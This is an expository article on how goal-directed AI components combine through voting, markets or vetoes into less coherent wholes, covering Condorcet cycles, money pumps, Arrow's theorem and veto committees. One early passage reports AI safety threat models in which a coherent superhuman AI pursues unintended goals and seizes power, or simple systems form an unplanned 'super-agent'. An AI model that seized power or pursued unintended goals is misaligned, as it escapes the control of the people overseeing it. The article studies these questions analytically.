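# When goal-directed AI components combine into a less coherent whole

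## What it means for a whole to be less coherent than its parts

An AI system may use a rule or process to combine the behaviour of several components, each pursuing a goal, into a single output. The system as a whole does not necessarily pursue a goal. Economists and philosophers encountered the same problem long ago in assemblies and markets, and most of the theory comes from their work.

Suppose a delivery firm uses three AI route planners. The first minimizes driving time, the second fuel and the third accidents. One morning the vans can take any of three routes:

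| Route | Minutes | Litres of fuel | Accidents per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 40 | 9 | 5 |
| Town | 50 | 6 | 8 |
| Coast road | 60 | 7 | 3 |

Each planner can rank the three routes, and the firm settles their disagreements by majority vote, two routes at a time. The majority prefers the motorway to the town route because it is quicker and safer, the town route to the coast road because it is quicker and uses less fuel, and the coast road to the motorway because it uses less fuel and has fewer accidents. Voting theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores for the three routes could explain these votes, because the motorway would need a higher score than itself.

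Each planner is a component, meaning a part that is well described on its own as pursuing a goal. The planners and the voting procedure together form the composite, and the voting procedure is its aggregation rule. A coherent system behaves as if it were maximizing one fixed utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Each planner is coherent in this sense, but the composite is not.

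AI safety researchers have approached this question from opposite directions. In the best-known misalignment scenario, an AI system with superhuman competence pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and perhaps seizes power along the way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that this scenario assumes the system remains a coherent optimizer over a long horizon. They expect the failures of incoherent systems to look more like industrial accidents. The opposite fear is that coherence could emerge unintentionally. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, describe how several simple AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose capabilities and goals differ from those of every member, and cite K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report on AI services among their sources for this possibility.

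### Preferences and expected utility

Decision theorists start from a preference relation, which specifies, for any two options, whether an agent finds the first at least as good as the second. The agent is indifferent between two options if it finds each at least as good as the other, and has a strict preference if this holds in only one direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two basic conditions on this relation. Completeness requires that, for any options A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, B at least as good as A, or both. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. When the number of options is finite, a relation meets both conditions exactly when each option can be given a number so that the agent finds one option at least as good as another if and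 only if its number is at least as high.

These numbers only rank the options, so they can't be used to compare gambles. An even gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in 1944 by having the agent rank gambles as well as sure outcomes, and by adding two conditions:

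- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that yields B with probability *p* and otherwise C is at least as good as one that yields A with probability *p* and otherwise C.

They proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function *u*, which is the sum of *p* × *u* over the possible outcomes. Only the zero point and the unit of *u* are arbitrary. For instance, a planner that minimizes average driving time finds the town route (50 minutes) exactly as good as an even gamble between the motorway (40) and the coast road (60). If the coast road has utility 0 and the motorway 1, the town route has 1/2. A planner with a delivery deadline at 52 minutes might rank the three routes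 in the same order but refuse any gamble with less than a 90 per cent chance of the motorway, and for that planner the town route has utility 0.9.

All of these conditions have critics, so a system that violates one is not necessarily making a mistake. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence in the early 1950s. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so independence rules out this combination of preferences, but plenty of people see nothing wrong with it.

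Completeness is harder to judge, because someone can have no preference between two options either because they value them equally or because their preferences are incomplete. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, distinguish these cases by making one option slightly worse. In their example, someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, and then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. If they had valued the two outings equally, the higher fare would make them prefer bowling. If they still have no preference, their preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent such preferences, because it assigns each option a real number, and of two real numbers either one is larger or they are equal. Bales and colleagues think that a rational agent can have incomplete preferences.

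The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an early version from 1955. Suppose the delivery firm holds a booking for the coast road and a broker offers exchanges. A majority of the planners votes to swap the coast road for the town route, then the town route for the motorway, and then to pay a small fee to swap the motorway for the coast road. The firm now has its original booking and less money, and the broker can start again. Each planner lost exactly one of the three votes. None of them would have made all three swaps if choosing alone, and by each planner's preferences the firm has paid for nothing.

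The pump works on a trader that takes each offer as it comes, but a trader that foresees the third offer could turn down the first. Bales and colleagues also describe a pump against an agent with incomplete preferences. The agent has no preference between A and B, or between A and B+, a slightly better version of B. It may swap A for B, pay ten cents to upgrade to B+, and then swap B+ for A. But its preferences allow the first and third swaps without requiring them, and Bales and colleagues grant that an agent may escape the loss if it commits to plans or takes its past choices into account. Cyclic preferences are worse in this respect, because at every step the agent strictly prefers what it is offered to what it has.

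### Three yardsticks

Experimenters rarely have a full list of a system's preferences, and many measure coherence in other ways. One is to ask whether the system is predictable as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues ascribe collective agency to a group when an observer can predict its behaviour by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Predictability is a matter of degree. For the three route planners, an observer who assumes one fixed ranking can predict at most two of the three majority votes, while coin tosses would get half of them right on average.

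Another measure of coherence is consistency over repeated runs. Hägele and colleagues give a model the same task many times and split its error into squared bias, which reflects how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which reflects how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the correct answer is 0, a model that always answers 1 has a mean squared error of 1, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 1 half the time and −1 the other half has the same mean squared error, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. Because the measure requires a correct answer, Hägele and colleagues could only measure how widely the answers scattered for open-ended questions, which have none.

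A system can be coherent by one of these measures and incoherent by another. If the firm always votes first on the motorway against the town route, and then on the winner against the coast road, its vans take the coast road every time. The composite is perfectly consistent over repeated runs, even though its preferences form a cycle. If the firm instead picks one planner at random each morning to make the decisions, the composite's choices on any given morning fit a single transitive ranking, but over a month the vans use all three routes in an unpredictable order. A coherent system can also make bad choices. A planner that always picks the slowest route satisfies the preference conditions, is easy to predict and has an error-incoherence of 0.

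Coherence can also be defined so loosely that any behavior qualifies. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which still maximizes expected utility under some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, with reference to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that such a function can be constructed for any behavior by rating what the creature actually did above every other history. Every action also maximizes a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same value. Jørgensen and colleagues remark that modelling something as an agent with a constant utility function yields no false predictions, but no informative ones either. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its policy would change under at least some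 changes elsewhere in the system. A planner that would stop choosing the motorway if roadworks doubled the driving time passes this test, while a program that always prints "motorway" does not.

The same trick can remove the firm's cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome holds that the description of an option should mention the alternatives on offer if they change how an agent sees that option. On that view, one could count "the motorway when the town route is the alternative" and "the motorway when the coast road is the alternative" as separate options. The majority's votes would then fit a utility function, but so would any other votes. The claim that a composite has no utility function is therefore always relative to a stated list of options, which in the firm's case is the three routes.

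### The independence thesis

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a mathematical account of how agents combine into larger ones, states what philosophers call the independence thesis, that rational agents might form irrational groups and irrational agents might form rational groups. It cites *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011), which makes a narrower claim about epistemic rationality, and in particular about whether a good method of inquiry for a lone scientist is also good for a community.

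The model in that paper is a network of scientists who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs and see their neighbours' results as well as their own. A method succeeds if the chance of choosing a best action approaches one as inquiry goes on. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues prove that some methods succeed for a scientist working alone but can fail when everyone in a group uses them. In one such method, a scientist tries a random action on round *n* with probability 1/*n*^*k*, where *k* is the number of people whose results she sees, including herself, and otherwise repeats whatever has done best so far. If she works alone, her chances of experimenting are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up without limit, so she keeps exploring indefinitely. If she also sees two colleagues' results, the chances are 1, 1/8, 1/27 and so on, which add up to about 1.2. When everyone works like this,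 the group soon stops exploring and can settle on an inferior action.

A group can also succeed where its members might fail alone. Suppose each scientist tries a favourite action with probability 1/*n* and otherwise does what has worked best so far. On her own, she can get stuck on an inferior action. In a connected network where every action is somebody's favourite, the best action is tried often enough to show that it is best, and everyone learns of it.

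Half of the independence thesis fails under a stricter standard, which requires a scientist's method to succeed whatever network she is in. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues prove that a group always succeeds if all its members use such methods. But a group can also succeed when no member meets this standard, as the group of scientists with favourites does. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues conclude that there is no single independence thesis, only many claims, some true and some false, depending on how one judges the members and the group.

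These theorems do not settle anything about composites with preferences. In them, a group is rational when all its members end up choosing well, and Garrabrant and colleagues observe that the group itself has no actions to choose from. For preferences and choices, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues point to older results in economics. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each choose rationally reach an outcome they both like less than another available one. The other is Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting.

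We should also expect to see one half of the thesis more often than the other. Rich and Liu (2024) argue in *The Independence Thesis in Practice* that an irrational group of rational members needs no special explanation, since nothing makes the separate actions of many individuals add up to the good of the group. They argue that a rational group of irrational members should arouse suspicion, because it would be quite a coincidence if people's errors regularly helped everyone else. Their argument is about groups that nobody designed, whereas an engineer can deliberately combine unreliable models so that their errors cancel. The claim that rational members can form an irrational group applies more directly to AI systems, at least where nobody has checked what the aggregation rule does to the components' goals.

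### Voters, traders and opponents

Most of the composites researchers have studied are made up of voters, traders or opponents. Voters submit rankings, judgments or votes to an aggregation rule, as the route planners do. A committee whose members each hold a veto is a variant of this. Traders exchange goods or bets at market prices without anyone adding up their preferences. A market is coherent if it has a representative agent, a single imagined utility maximizer whose choices match the traders' combined choices. Opponents are systems that train or argue against each other, such as a program that looks for attacks and another that blocks them. They often play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

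The families differ in whether the components have any reason to make the whole more coherent. When the broker pumps money out of the delivery firm, all three planners would do better under a rule that stopped it, provided they can agree on one. Two opponents in a zero-sum game never have a shared reason like this, because any change that helps one hurts the other.

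## What the voting theorems prove

The three route planners form the smallest possible Condorcet cycle. Write A for the motorway, B for the town route and C for the coast road:

| Planner | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A | B | C |
| Fuel | B | C | A |
| Accidents | C | A | B |

Two of the three planners prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, with a different pair forming the majority each time.

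The broker's money pump works even if every swap costs a fee. Suppose each planner values a rise of one place in its own ranking at €1 of the firm's money, and the broker charges 90 cents per swap. Starting from A, majorities vote to pay for C, then for B, then for A again, because each swap lifts two planners by one place and drops the third by two. After these three swaps, the firm is back at A and has lost €2.70. Adding up the planners' gains and losses would have ruled out the first swap, but that requires measured utilities, and the planners submit only rankings.

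### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one rule, and Kenneth Arrow asked in 1950 whether any other could do better. His theorem covers every rule that takes a ranking from each voter, ties allowed, and returns a collective preference relation. He set four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings the voters might hold.
- Pareto condition: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, so does the collective.
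- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective preference between x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.
- Collective rationality: the collective relation is always complete and transitive.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, any rule that meets all four conditions has a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences the collective shares whatever the other voters want. The firm could meet Arrow's conditions by ignoring two of its planners. Any other way of meeting them would not be much more attractive, because one planner would still be a dictator.

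Many voting theorists respond by giving up independence. The Borda count, for instance, gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Each of the three routes then gets three points, so the composite is indifferent between them. If a landslide makes the coast road the worst route by every measure, the fuel planner's ranking becomes B, A, C and the accident planner's becomes A, B, C. The motorway then gets five points and the town route four. The composite now prefers the motorway to the town route, even though every planner still ranks those two in the same order as before.

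Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, use the same two sets of rankings to argue that independence is too strong a requirement. After the landslide, a two-to-one majority seems a good reason to rank A above B. Before it, B had the same majority over C, and C over A, so a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike cannot follow one of these majorities without following all three. They would let the margin needed for a collective preference depend on the rest of the rankings.

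Giving up independence has a practical drawback, however, because adding one option can reverse the order of others. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated accuracy, speed and output length as three voters that rank language models, and combined the rankings by average rank, which is equivalent to the Borda count. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they ranked the 15 most accurate models, then added one more model and ranked them again. In 44 subjects, the addition reversed the order of at least two of the original 15.

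The usual proof of Arrow's theorem shows why the Condorcet cycle is so hard to avoid. Call a group of voters decisive if the collective prefers x to y whenever all the group's members do. By the Pareto condition, all the voters together are decisive. Take any decisive group with two or more members, split it into two parts, and give the voters these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | x, y, z |
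| Second part of the group | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, x, y |

The whole group prefers y to z, so the collective does too. If the collective also prefers y to x, the second part of the group has prevailed against everyone else. If not, the collective ranks x at least as high as y, so by transitivity it prefers x to z, as only the first part does. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed on one pair of options.

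The proof must still extend this result to other pairs. Suppose the smaller group prevails for x over y, and consider a profile (a full set of the voters' rankings) in which its members rank x above y and y above z, while everyone else puts y above both x and z. The collective prefers x to y because the group prevails, and y to z by the Pareto condition, so it prefers x to z, however the other voters rank those two. By independence, the group therefore prevails for x over z in every profile. Repeating this step covers every pair. We can therefore keep splitting decisive groups until only one voter, the dictator, is left.

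Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, drop transitivity, keep Arrow's other conditions, and prove that any rule without a dictator produces a cycle for some profile. An earlier proof by D'Antoni covered only rankings without ties. In outline, they take a smallest group whose support is enough to put x above y. Without a dictator, this group has at least two members. Some members rank the options x, y, z, and the rest rank them z, x, y. Everyone outside the group ranks them y, z, x. Only the second set of members opposes y over z, and only the first opposes z over x. Each set is only part of a smallest winning group, so it loses, and the collective prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For majority voting among three planners, the smallest winning group has two members, and the construction gives the rankings at the start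 of this section.

Livson and Prokopenko also prove that some profile produces a cycle through every option on the list. This is worse than a cycle among three options, which may leave a fourth that the collective prefers to all three. But the cycle may contain ties, as long as at least one step is a strict preference, so a designer who can accept ties has slightly more freedom.

### What weaker demands buy

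We can use that room by requiring transitivity only of strict preferences and not of ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in the late 1960s that Arrow's other conditions then lead to an oligarchy, which is a group (or a single dictator) that gets its way whenever its members agree. Each member can also block any collective preference against its own.

The oligarchy comes from the overlaps between winning groups. If one group can secure x over y and another can secure y over z, transitivity puts x above z, but only voters who belong to both groups need to prefer x to z. The overlap must therefore be able to win by itself. With finitely many voters, taking overlaps repeatedly leaves one smallest winning group, which every winning group contains. Conversely, *Computability of simple games* (2007) notes that strict collective preferences are transitive if the overlap of any two winning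 groups wins and adding voters to a winning group never makes it lose. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) derives oligarchies from a broad family of consistency requirements, for rules that treat all comparisons alike.

If all three planners form the oligarchy, the firm has no strict preference among the three routes, so nobody can money-pump it around the cycle. It still has no utility function, for the same reason as the person choosing between bowling and a picnic. All three prefer the motorway without a toll to the motorway with one, but they disagree about how the town route compares with each, so the firm has no strict preference between the town route and either version.

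A still weaker demand is that strict preferences never form a cycle. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) points out that, with a finite list of options, this is exactly what guarantees that some option has nothing preferred to it. The economists Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that, even with this weaker demand, Arrow's remaining conditions give at least one voter a veto if the group has four or more voters and a single changed vote can break a tie.

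Julian Blau and Rajat Deb reached a similar result in 1977 without the condition about ties. According to Holliday and Kelley, Blau and Deb assumed that the rule treats all options alike and that extra support never hurts an option. Some voter then has a veto if there are at least as many options as voters. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) notes that the proof still works with a weaker requirement than the absence of cycles.

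The reason is a larger version of the planners' cycle. Suppose five voters rank five options in the same circular order, but each starts at a different option. Four of the five then prefer each option to the next one around the circle. If no single voter could block those four, the collective would adopt all of these preferences, which form a cycle.

The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura turned this into an exact limit in 1979. The Nakamura number of a rule is the size of the smallest collection of winning groups with no voter who belongs to all of them. A rule defined by its winning groups never produces a cycle if there are fewer options than its Nakamura number. Otherwise, some combination of voters' preferences produces one. If some voter belongs to every winning group, the number is infinite.

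Take ten components and a rule that requires seven votes. Each smallest winning group leaves out three components. Three such groups leave out at most nine, so at least one component belongs to all of them, but four groups can leave out all ten. The Nakamura number is therefore 4: the rule is safe with three options and can cycle with four. To see the cycle, divide the components into blocks of three, three, two and two:

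| Components | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
| 2 | C, D, A, B |
| 2 | D, A, B, C |

Only one block opposes each step from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so every step has at least seven votes. Raising the requirement to eight votes raises the Nakamura number to 5, so four options can no longer produce a cycle. Simple majority voting has a Nakamura number of 3, except with four voters, where it is 4.

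For a group of any size, cycles are impossible if a collective preference requires more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, where *k* is the number of options. This threshold is 75 per cent for four options and 95 per cent for twenty. Holliday and Kelley call such thresholds impractically high for many elections. A composite that chooses among thousands of plans would need near-unanimity to rule out cycles, and would usually have no preference.

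### Control of the agenda

The planners always choose whichever of the three routes they vote on last, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the route. For example, if the planners vote first between the town route and the coast road, the vans take the motorway.

Any fixed order would stop the broker's pump, but a majority vote on which order to adopt would produce the same cycle, because choosing an order amounts to choosing a route.

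Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 how far this power can reach when the options are points in a space of two or more dimensions. Suppose three AI agents, each acting for one town, vote on where to build a depot, and each wants it as near its own town as possible. The towns lie at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 9), in kilometres east and north of the first town. The current plan puts the depot at (5, 3), near the middle. An agenda setter proposes three changes in turn:

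| Site | Km from first town | Km from second town | Km from third town | Agents in favour of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | |
| (1, 5) | 5.1 | 10.3 | 5.7 | First and third |
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 10.0 | 5.1 | Second and third |
| (10, −9) | 13.5 | 9.0 | 18.7 | First and second |

Three majority votes have moved the depot to a site that is farther from every town than the original one. McKelvey proved that a chain of majority votes leads from any site to any other unless some site ties or beats every other. Such a site is unusual when there are two or more dimensions. Norman Schofield extended the result in 1978 to a much wider class of preferences, though Jeffrey Banks later corrected some of Schofield's proofs.

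The agenda setter succeeds only if it knows what the agents want, it can propose any site, and the agents vote on each proposal without considering the next. The third agent gains 600 metres from the move to (10, 10), but would have had good reason to vote against it if it had foreseen the later move to (10, −9).

### How often cycles occur

These results concern what can happen with some set of rankings, not how often it happens. Arrow later said he had shown only that every system can work badly at times, and many political scientists think cycles are too rare to matter.

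If three voters each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, a probability of 5.6 per cent. The probability rises to about 8.8 per cent as the number of voters grows, and adding options raises it more. In simulations with 25 voters, the chance that no option beats all the others was 8.4 per cent with three options, 24.2 per cent with five and 47.5 per cent with ten.

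Switching to another voting rule that satisfies independence cannot eliminate the problem for random rankings, unless the new rule is undesirable in other ways. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) draws on strengthened versions of Arrow's theorem, which show that if such a rule rarely produces intransitive results, it must be close to an undesirable rule that never produces them, such as a dictatorship.

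Cycles are usually rarer among real voters than among voters who rank at random. An analysis of 883 three-candidate contests, drawn from the ballots of 84 real elections, found cycles in 0.7 per cent. A database of 189 ranked elections in the United States from 2004 to 2022 contained one cycle. A summary of 37 older studies counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4 per cent, but people are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle. Cycles are more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found them in 17 per cent of its non-political polls with at least ten votes, but in only 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. An ensemble of AI components is likely to be closer in size to the small polls.

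Cycles are rare when voters see the options in roughly the same way. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of voters is always transitive if their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each voter has a favourite position and likes options less the farther they lie from it in either direction. Preferences about room temperature are a natural example. Of any three options on such a line, no voter ranks the middle one last. In the planners' cycle, every route is somebody's last choice, so the routes can't be placed on such a line.

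Gordienko and colleagues found both patterns when they treated performance measures as voters ranking language models. On formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by a Qwen1.5 model and then GPT-3.5. The Qwen model was the fastest and GPT-4 the slowest. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, which ranked highest, and the Qwen model gave the longest. Two of the three measures therefore ranked GPT-4 above the Qwen model, two ranked the Qwen model above GPT-3.5, and two ranked GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which is the same kind of cycle as in the planners' example. On human aging, three measures each ranked a different model first, but their rankings were single-peaked and the majority ranking was transitive.

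Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This doesn't refute the claim that cycles are rare, because the search was so wide. They tried every set of three measures out of six with every trio from more than twenty models, or roughly 30,000 combinations per subject. If the measures had ranked the models at random, about one combination in 18 would have produced a cycle, so a search this large would almost certainly have found one in every subject.

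Their other count is more informative about frequency. They fixed 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures in advance and tested each combination on every subject. Majority voting gave a transitive ranking in 93.7 per cent of cases, compared with 66.6 per cent for random rankings of the same sizes. The rate depended heavily on how far the measures pursued different aims:

| Voters | Transitive majority rankings |
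|---|---|
| Three accuracy measures | 100% |
| Two accuracy measures, one efficiency measure | 99.9% |
| One accuracy measure, two efficiency measures | 80.8% |

Four of the six measures in this count were variants of accuracy, which helps to explain the high overall figure. Gordienko and colleagues ranked seven classification programs separately by accuracy, training time and test time on datasets from OpenML, another benchmark collection. The majority ranking was transitive on only 40 of 80 datasets.

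Developers often train language models with a reward model, which gives every possible response a single score based on people's comparisons. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, leaving ties aside, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. If there is a cycle, a reward model still behaves as a coherent whole, but it must contradict the majority on at least one pair of responses.

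They then assume that each response has a positive weight and that each person ranks the responses by lottery. A response's chance of taking first place is proportional to its weight, second place is drawn the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. With three or more people and weights between two fixed bounds, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − *c*₁e^(−*c*₂*n*), where *n* is the number of responses and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows.

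We can see why by using equal weights, which make all rankings equally likely, and dividing 300 responses into 100 separate trios. With three people, each trio has a one-in-18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, so the probability that none does is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3 per cent. The 300 responses also contain many other trios, so the true probability of having no cycle at all is even lower.

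A cycle may do no harm if the composite only has to pick the best response. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them with between 51 and 53 per cent of the vote. They prove that the chance of having a response that beats all the others also tends to zero in their model, but much more slowly than the chance of having no cycle. With three people it falls roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses make such a winner only about ten times less likely.

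The near certainty depends on the model's assumptions about preferences. The weights stay within fixed bounds, so no response can be so good or so bad that nearly everyone agrees about it, however long the list grows. People also draw their rankings independently from the same lottery, which leaves out any shared line of the kind Black described. In the MMLU data, where three measures ranked nine models, Gordienko and colleagues found a transitive majority ranking in 80 per cent of cases, whereas random rankings would give 14 per cent.

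### Testing a particular ensemble

Arrow's theorem is about voting rules that must handle every possible combination of voters' preferences, but the components of a particular ensemble may never hold most of those combinations. If two of the firm's planners always agreed, for example, majority voting would follow those two and never cycle. We also can't infer from the theorem how much a cycle would cost. If the firm votes once each morning and then sends out its vans, the broker has no chance to take its money through repeated trades.

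One can often check the actual rankings instead. Gordienko and colleagues suggest computing the majority preference for every pair of options. If these preferences are transitive, they can serve as the composite's ranking. If not, one option may still beat all the others. If none does, one can look for a shortlist, the smallest group of options that all beat everything outside it. Of the 40 OpenML datasets without a transitive ranking, 21 had a single program that beat all the others, 18 had a shortlist smaller than the full set of seven programs, and one had a shortlist of all seven. The result holds only for the options checked, since a new option can form a cycle with two old ones.

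## What follows when every component has a veto

Suppose the delivery firm gives up majority voting and changes its booking only when all three planners agree. Every swap among the three routes hurts at least one planner, so the broker's money pump no longer works, and the vans keep using whichever route the firm booked first.

With majority voting, whoever set the order of the votes could choose the route. With vetoes, the route depends on the starting point and the order of the offers. After the landslide makes the coast road the worst route by every measure, all three planners would leave it for either of the others, but they still disagree about whether the motorway or the town route is better. The firm takes whichever of the two the broker offers first and stays there.

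The firm's preferences are incomplete, and each extra component tends to leave more pairs of options unranked. If *n* components rank the options at random, they all agree on a given pair with probability 1/2^(*n*−1). On average, three components agree on a quarter of the pairs, and ten agree on one pair in 512.

### Weymark's theorem

A designer might hope for a rule that leaves fewer gaps and still has no dictator. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, showed how little room there is. Where Gibbard had weakened transitivity, Weymark kept it in full and dropped completeness. He proved that Arrow's other conditions then produce a group of voters with two properties:

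- If all its members strictly prefer x to y, so does the collective.
- If two of its members have opposite strict preferences between x and y, the collective does not rank x and y at all.

A small group leaves fewer pairs of options unranked, but it overrides all other components whenever its members agree. A group of one is Arrow's dictator. If the rule treats all components alike, the group has to include all of them, so each has a veto. The best-known such rule is the strong Pareto rule, which ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every component does. Weymark used his theorem to show which conditions uniquely determine this rule.

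The usual proof of Arrow's theorem helps explain where the vetoes come from. It splits a decisive group in two and shows that a smaller group can prevail. That step relies on completeness, which means that if the collective does not prefer y to x, it must rank x at least as high as y. Without completeness, the collective can leave x and y unranked, so the splitting may stop at a group with several members.

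Each member of this smallest decisive group can block the collective. Suppose the collective ranked x at least as high as y although some members prefer y to x. Take a third option z, which every member ranks below y and which the objectors rank above x. The whole group prefers y to z, so the collective does too, and by transitivity it prefers x to z. The objectors prefer z to x, so the rest of the group has prevailed without them, however anyone outside the group ranks z. By the same steps as in Arrow's proof, the rest of the group is then decisive for every pair, which contradicts the assumption that no smaller group is decisive.

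Gibbard's oligarchs also block each other, but when they disagree, the group is indifferent between the options. An indifferent agent will swap one option for the other without being paid. If the firm is indifferent between the town route and the motorway, whether or not the motorway has a toll, the broker can get it to swap the toll-free motorway for the town route, and then the town route for the motorway with a toll. All three planners like that less than the toll-free motorway. If the firm instead keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference, it refuses both swaps.

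Arrow's theorem still holds, under certain conditions, when the components themselves have incomplete preferences. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* shows this and gives a similar result for rules that only have to pick the best options.

### Several utility functions at once

No single utility function can represent incomplete preferences, but several can do it together. If each component *i* has a utility function *u*ᵢ, the composite finds x at least as good as y exactly when *u*ᵢ(x) ≥ *u*ᵢ(y) for every *i*. If one component strictly prefers x and another strictly prefers y, the composite has a preference gap, meaning it finds neither option at least as good as the other.

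The reverse is also true for a finite list of options. Any transitive preferences, however many gaps they have, match those of some committee whose members each have a complete ranking and a veto. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives the example of an agent that likes mushrooms and pepperoni on its pizza. It prefers either topping to plain cheese and both toppings to one, but between mushroom and pepperoni it keeps whichever it has. A committee of two would behave the same way if one member cared only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms.

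The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of committee members that can reproduce it. In Wentworth's example it is two. Now suppose that there are three toppings, and that the agent prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and at least one more. This agent has no preference between a mushroom pizza and one with pepperoni and olives, so some member of the committee must rank the mushroom pizza higher. Some member must also rank the pepperoni pizza above one with mushrooms and olives. It can't be the same member, because these rankings would form a cycle:

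- mushroom above pepperoni and olives
- pepperoni and olives at least as high as pepperoni
- pepperoni above mushroom and olives
- mushroom and olives at least as high as mushroom.

Each topping therefore needs its own member, and the order dimension is three. With ten toppings there are 1,024 possible pizzas, and the committee needs ten members.

We can't use the order dimension to count a system's actual components. The three route planners, each with a veto, have no preference as a group among the three routes, but the same would be true of two planners with exactly opposite rankings. A system with no separate parts can also have incomplete preferences.

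Preferences between gambles require a more complex representation. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) uses a theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley, which represents an agent's state of mind by a set of pairs, each with one function for probabilities and one for desirability. The set includes every coherent way of filling the gaps. If the firm prefers the toll-free motorway to the one with a toll, and has no preference between the town route and either, the town route can be ranked in five ways, counting ties. A committee needs only two of these rankings, one with the town route at the top and one with it at the bottom, to reproduce the firm's preferences between sure outcomes.

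### Why nobody can pump the committee

Many arguments for modelling advanced AI systems as utility maximizers rest on the claim that any other system can be exploited. Wentworth offered the veto committee as a counterexample. It has no utility function, yet no series of trades can leave it with the same goods but less money. Such a series would leave every member worse off, so at least one of the trades would lower some member's utility, and that member would veto it.

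Wentworth also used committees to explain choices that depend on history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston when arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York when arriving from Philadelphia. One can describe this with two hidden states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". The traveller can't move directly between them and has no preference for either over the other. Wentworth's main example was financial markets, where the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders.

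But a committee that never loses money can still miss chances to gain. Suppose the firm has booked the motorway with a toll. The broker offers to swap this for the town route, and would then swap the town route for the toll-free motorway. The time planner vetoes the first swap, so the firm keeps paying the toll.

### Contracting the vetoes away

Wentworth later changed his mind about what such a committee would do. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, had argued to him that its members would make contracts with each other until the whole had a utility function. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells their conversation. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, worked the idea out with themselves as the committee:

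| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

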